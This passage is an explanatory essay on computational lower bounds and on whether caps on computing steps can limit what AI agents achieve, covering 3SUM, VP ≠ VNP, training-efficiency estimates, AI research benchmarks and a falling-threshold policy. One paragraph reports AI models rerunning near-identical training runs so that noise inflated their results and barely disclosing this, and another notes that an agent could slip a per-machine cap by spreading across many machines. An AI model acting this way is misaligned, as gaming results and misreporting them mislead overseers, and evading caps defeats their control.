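This grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0, so the lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported. The improvement over trying all combinations of truth values, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, is small at practical sizes. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, then among formulas with more than 16 variables, E would be less than n only for those with more than 65,536, and it would still be about 0.66n at n = 2¹⁰⁰.

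Researchers had made a similar assumption about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. They assumed that no program could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* reports that Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved it in time proportional to n^1.9992.

A faster algorithm can also lead to a lower bound. Ryan Williams developed a method that starts by assuming that certain hard problems have small circuits. A program could then guess such a circuit and check it with a fast satisfiability algorithm. If this saves enough time, the program solves some problems faster than a version of the hierarchy theorem allows, so the small circuits cannot exist. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) states that the new algorithm from OpenAI and Anthropic already implies a bound that grows faster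 than n, which no earlier technique could prove. The bound applies to Eᴺᴾ, the class of problems that programs can solve in exponential time if they get answers to NP questions in a single step.

### Adding and multiplying

Much stronger bounds are possible for computations that may only add and multiply. The most important one concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

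The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of n! products. A program can compute the determinant in polynomial time, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations. The permanent is useful for counting. Suppose each row stands for a worker and each column for a job, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

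In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that circuits using only addition and multiplication cannot compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. This conjecture is usually called VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that small circuits of this kind can compute, and VNP contains exponentially long sums of such polynomials. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so it belongs to VP only if the two classes are equal.

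Anthropic proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another proof later that day. Both companies provided versions in Lean. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2 to the power c · (log n)^(4/3), for some constant c > 0. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3.

These bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, because n^k is 2 to the power k · log n, and (log n)^(4/3) outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, but they are far below 2ⁿ. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would be about three million operations. The bound would exceed n³ only for n above 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

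Both proofs use diagonalisation, the method behind the hierarchy theorem, but apply it to the permanent, a function mathematicians were already studying for other reasons. The bounds hold for ordinary numbers and for most other number systems. They fail in systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P equals NP, because a program that works on individual bits may be able to do things that circuits of additions and multiplications cannot. *VP ≠ VNP* illustrates the difference between the two settings. Deciding whether a circuit of logic gates can output 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, even if the circuit has only two layers. The corresponding question for an arithmetic circuit is whether the polynomial it computes is always zero, and a program can answer that quickly, with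 a small chance of error, by trying random numbers.

The lower bound for matrix multiplication does not cover circuits that work on bits. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that the n^(9/4) bound is expected to hold for them too, but to take a long time to prove.

### P versus NP

Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson had put the probability that they differ at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He thought a proof might follow soon but would not guess when.

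Lance Fortnow is also convinced that they differ, but in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he predicts that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every efficient program fails, including every neural network with any setting of its weights, and he sees no good approach. One reader objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler stated it.

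Even a proof that P ≠ NP would concern only programs that give the exact answer on every input. It would show that any such program for 3-SAT exceeds every polynomial time limit on infinitely many formulas, but it would not show that those formulas are common or that anyone needs to solve them. A program that is allowed to give approximate answers, or to fail on some inputs, could avoid the bound.

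Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. He writes that nobody knows a much faster method than trying every group of 300. P ≠ NP would not rule out a program that finds such a group quickly in Facebook's actual network. Fortnow notes that existing solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about. Even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use.

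## Does a cap on steps bound what an agent achieves?

A government or a company could cap the steps an agent takes while it works, or the steps that go into training it. One short argument is that such caps are worthless because a better program always exists. Another is that a cap is enough whenever the best known method for a task takes more steps than the cap allows.

### The argument that caps are worthless

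This argument is a reconstruction of what someone might conclude from Blum's theorem, not a quotation from a particular author:

1. Some problems have no fastest program.
2. So whatever program an agent runs, a much faster one exists.
3. So under any cap, a better program could always achieve more.
4. The agent can move to the better program.
5. So a cap on steps does not limit what the agent can achieve.

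The first statement is true, but the second follows only for functions with speedup, and sorting by comparisons isn't one of them. For a million items, no comparison sort can save more than about 7% of merge sort's comparisons in the worst case, because of the lower bound on how many are needed.

The third statement is false even for functions with speedup. Every program for Hartmanis and Hopcroft's function f needs more than h(n/2) memory cells on almost all inputs, and h(n/2) eventually exceeds any fixed number. A program that visits more cells than the cap allows steps exceeds the cap. So under a fixed cap, every program for f fails on all but finitely many inputs. A faster program may succeed on a few more inputs, but on any finite set of inputs some program is the best, so the improvements end.

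A better program can achieve more under the same cap when the cap grows with the input. If the cap is h(n − 1,000) cells, the obvious program for f may exceed it, while a better program stays within it for almost all n. But some growing caps, such as h(n/2) cells, are too small for any program for f.

The fourth statement fails because no procedure can find the faster programs in every case when the speedup is large. Searching also uses up steps. Suppose an agent knows only insertion sort and is limited to one million comparisons, including any it uses to search for a faster method. Without searching, it can be sure of sorting 1,414 items. Merge sort needs about 14,800 comparisons for a list of that length, so a search that finds merge sort is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 985,000 comparisons. If the search takes 900,000, the remaining 100,000 are enough to sort about 7,700 items.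 If it takes 990,000, the agent can sort only about 1,000 items and would have done better not to search.

For ordinary tasks, then, an agent under a cap can gain a lot from a better program, up to some limit. The second argument assumes that we know this limit.

### The argument that caps are enough

1. The best known method for a task takes more than T steps.
2. So the task takes more than T steps.
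3. The agent cannot take more than T steps.
4. So the agent cannot do the task.

The second statement does not follow from the first. The argument requires a lower bound on the number of steps, but a known method shows only how many steps are enough. Researchers have proved strong lower bounds for only a few useful problems.

A defender of the argument could reply that decades of failed attempts to find a faster method are good evidence that none exists. This reply was tested in October 2026 on two problems whose best known methods had not improved for decades.

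### Two exponents that fell

The textbook method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, takes about n² steps. For all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network, the classical methods take about n³ steps for n points. Earlier improvements to both had reduced the number of steps only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, so researchers assumed that the exponents 2 and 3 were optimal and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

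*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The algorithm uses existing translations that turn both problems into the question of which pairs of points, from a long list, have a common neighbour in a network. Researchers had used these translations as evidence that the network question was hard. The same translations now produce faster algorithms, because a fast method for the network question also gives a fast method for the original problems.

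We can answer the network question by multiplying two matrices whose entries are 1 for a link and 0 for no link. Each entry of the product is the number of neighbours that two points share. The new algorithm saves work by computing only the entries that matter. The difficulty is skipping the others without losing the savings from computing many entries together.

*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) explains how this is possible, though with weaker exponents. Computing an entry p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ normally takes two multiplications. The paper's rule instead adds six products that many entries share and subtracts one product used only for that entry. For a chosen whole number k, the rule uses 6ᵏ shared products for k · 6ᵏ⁻¹ entries, or 6/k per entry. With k = 81, each entry takes about 1.07 multiplications, including its unshared product. Applying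 the rule repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix multiplies the savings, and at each stage the algorithm computes only what the required entries depend on.

The smallest k that their proof allows is 81. A single use of the rule then covers a matrix product with about 10²⁶ rows and 10³⁸ columns, which is too large for any computer to store.

The improved exponents also save few steps at realistic sizes. If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves 1.1% of the steps for a million numbers and 1.6% for a billion. With a cap of 10¹² steps, the longest list it could handle would grow from 1,000,000 numbers to about 1,005,500. For shortest paths, the saving is 0.7% for a million points and 1% for a billion.

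But the constant factors matter, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous". If the new 3SUM algorithm's constant were only twice that of the old one, it would be faster only for lists of more than about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths, the previous best algorithm was already faster than n³ by a factor of 2^(c·√(log n)), for some constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this factor is about 22 for a million points. The new factor, n^0.0005, exceeds the old one only when n is greater than 2^4,000,000.

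The discovery barely changes what anyone can compute under a cap today, but it weakens failed attempts as evidence that no faster method exists. The assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths had survived decades of work by specialists. For some problems, only the evidence has changed. Nobody has a faster method for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, but the main reason for believing that n² steps are necessary has disappeared.

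Some of the old evidence was proofs about restricted programs. Any method that solves 3SUM only by testing the signs of weighted sums of three of the numbers needs about n² tests. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that about n · log² n tests are enough if each can involve six of the numbers. For a million numbers, that is about 400 million tests instead of a trillion, ignoring constants and the work of choosing the tests. The new algorithm also avoids the restriction, but does so by replacing the numbers with a network and counting triangles. A lower bound can therefore support a cap only if the agent must work within the model the proof covers.

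### How quickly AI training becomes cheaper

When governments discuss capping computing steps, they mostly mean the steps used to train AI models. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations in a training run its training compute. Better training methods lower the compute needed to reach a given performance, and several groups have estimated how quickly that amount has fallen.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates of how fast the required compute falls. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it falls by a factor of about four each year, or by half every six months. A third estimate, based on the prices of open models, is a factor of three each year.

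If the compute needed for some capability halves every eight months, it halves six times in four years, so it falls by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. A cap 64 times too low for that capability today would allow it four years from now.

Other estimates differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 each year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and includes improvements made after the main training run. Small differences between yearly rates become very large over four years.

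| Estimate | Factor in one year | Factor in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 16 to 1,296 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 | 64 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 to 60 | 65,536 to 13 million |

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of 13 each year. Prices also fall when hardware becomes cheaper, so this figure doesn't measure how much the number of steps has fallen.

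A more useful measure for judging a cap is how much capability rises while compute stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this by comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. Its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. The highest estimate is sixteen times the lowest, so this approach does not settle the question either.

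Progress may also be slower under a low cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that the innovations they did not test contributed less than another factor of 10.

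They attribute most of the difference to improvements that save more compute at larger scales. One is the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. In their experiments, transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this pattern holds generally, a cap that keeps training runs small also prevents much of the benefit of better methods. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

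In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A method might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁰ operations would then remove most of the method's value. Davidson agrees that such methods make it harder for AI to keep improving itself without more hardware, but he expects the difference to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

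### Can agents find better methods themselves?

People found most of the improvements behind these estimates. An agent that could find such improvements itself would get more out of a fixed budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to this by giving AI models and human experts the same limited computing time for research.

TasteVal consists of eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. A second AI model, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI, or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, six times on each task. They recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models' results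 with the best expert result on each task.

The main measure is the expert's computing time divided by the computing time a model needs to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to taking about 17 hours to reach a score that takes the expert 40. Since December 2025, the factor for the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with about every 14 months before then.

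The final scores have improved much more slowly. Measured from a simple baseline, the best score within the full 40 hours has doubled every 14.6 months relative to the expert's, with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, models would need one-sixteenth of the computing time to reach a given score, but their scores within the full budget would rise by a factor of only 1.8. The second figure is more relevant to a cap, because a cap fixes the budget and not the score.

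Even this budget does not count thinking. Only experiments use up the 40 hours, so a model can think for any length of time within the 120. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

The models improved on known methods rather than inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found no major component that was new to the literature in any of 540 final submissions, nor in the experts' submissions. The tasks can also be scored quickly and reliably, which is often not true of real research. When the models were no longer told how submissions would be scored on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

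Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method, 75 times the compute allowed in a TasteVal run. The models had no internet access and had to improve on a strong existing method. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. People had recently published this method, but neither model had seen it.

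GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and correcting for this and for gains outside the rules leaves only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and said little or nothing about this in their reports. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they still did not match its score.

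This is one test with one target, but it bears on whether an agent can find and switch to a better program when one exists. People had already found the better training method, but the models did not find it with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In the same month, however, Claude's algorithm for 3SUM became public, after specialists had failed to find one for decades. One difference is that a mathematical proof can be checked step by step, while testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results.

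METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the acceleration. These estimates come from its November report on Anthropic, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

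### Approximate answers and different problems

Even a proved lower bound would not show that caps are enough, because the agent may not need to solve the exact problem. The writer Gwern makes this point in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, against people who expect computational complexity to keep AI weak.

Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as those designers. The successor would have about 70% of the AI's intelligence, so the process would die out.

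Gwern replies that such arguments usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that an agent can often settle for less. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No known method is fast on every instance, but researchers have found the exact answer for one with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which is less than 500 kilometres on a route of a million.

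An agent can also use what it knows about its inputs, as a program does when it sorts small whole numbers by counting them. Or it can change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use lasers to measure distances if it sees less well than a person. In these cases, a lower bound for the original task is still true, but it no longer limits what the agent achieves.

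Gwern adds that a capable agent may obtain more computers, and doubts that an AI confined to one machine forever could be very intelligent. This objection concerns enforcement, since a cap on one machine's steps does not limit an agent that can run on a thousand machines.

### Caps that fall over time

A government can lower a compute cap as methods improve, so supporters of caps need not claim that a cap will work forever. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses a plan to lower a cap in this way. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI.

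Under this plan, states would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chip production and check one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that makes AI models more capable in general or makes it easier to spread a training run over many small sites.

The plan concentrates on training because training is easier to monitor than use. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few are enough to run it. Containing a dangerous model after training would therefore require controlling far more machines. Deleting it may not help, since a state would struggle to prove to others that no copies remain.

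Barnett estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so the threshold must fall too. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a government sets the threshold just below that. If the required compute halves every eight months, the threshold has to fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ within four years. If the government follows this schedule but the required compute actually falls by a factor of 60 each year, after one year the threshold allows about 21 times as much compute as the capability requires.

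A lower threshold also brings smaller computers under control. Barnett expects compute caps to become infeasible if progress continues, for example when one consumer GPU is enough to train a dangerous model. If training takes 100,000 GPUs now and its duration stays the same, halving the compute needed every eight months would bring it down to a single GPU in about 11 years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 each year, this would take less than 3 years, and at a factor of 1.6, about 24 years. These figures assume that the gains continue and apply equally to small training runs, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question.

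This is why the plan also restricts research. Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work. So few people can advance the leading methods that a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But researchers could move to states that refuse inspections, and interviews would achieve little once AI systems do the research. Barnett also considers published progress almost impossible to reverse, because other people already know the methods.

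Some models also become more capable when they run for longer, and a cap on training does not cover those extra steps. Barnett replies that large amounts of this computing may still need big data centres, which can be monitored.

Like the argument that caps are enough, a moving cap of this kind relies on the best known methods, but regulators treat those methods as an estimate that needs regular correction. The cap can delay a capability without proof that the capability is impossible below the threshold. How well it works depends on whether regulators learn of better methods before others use them.

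### A guarantee that would hold

A cap supports a firm conclusion if someone can prove a statement of this form:

Any program for machine M that is at most L bits long, uses at most S bits of memory and stops within T steps scores at most s on task F, for inputs of length n chosen in a stated way.

M must specify the alphabet, the instructions and the number of processors, because each changes what a step can do. If the agent can copy itself, T must count the steps of all copies together. S limits the agent's storage, and anything the agent can look up elsewhere counts as input. Setting a minimum score for F, instead of requiring perfect answers, allows for approximation. How the inputs are chosen also matters, because a program can do badly in the worst case and still do well on the inputs that actually occur.

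L has to include everything stored in advance. Barnett notes that the best models available for download take up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is enough to store the answers to every yes-or-no question that is 42 bits long. Training such a model may take 10²⁶ operations, and a cap on the finished model's steps doesn't cover them.

We can prove a guarantee of this form for the earlier task of checking whether a string of two million bits contains a 1. Let M be a Turing machine with one input tape that holds one bit per square, and let T be a million. Half the time the string contains only zeros, and otherwise it contains a single 1 in a random place.

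In a million steps, a program can read at most half the string, so if there is a 1, the program finds it at most half the time. If it misses the 1, it sees only zeros and has to give the same answer as for a string with no 1. Its best choice is to answer "no 1". It is then right whenever the string is all zeros, which is half of all cases, and whenever it finds the 1, which is at most another quarter. So no program is right more than 75% of the time, however long it is and however much memory it has, even if it makes random choices.

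The proof also shows how the guarantee could fail in practice. Two copies with a million steps each could together read the whole string. If someone wrote the number of 1s at the start of the tape, one copy could answer at once, because the proof doesn't cover inputs that include the count.

For very small programs, we can establish a guarantee by trying them all, as in the earlier search that takes 27 days for programs of up to 60 bits. But 60 bits is less than eight characters of text, and a model that fills a terabyte is far too large for this method.

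A guarantee for such a model would require a lower bound. To prove one for a task like finding security flaws in software, someone would first have to define the score and the range of inputs precisely. The proof would then have to cover every program that fits in a terabyte, but researchers have proved only weak general lower bounds even for 3-SAT.
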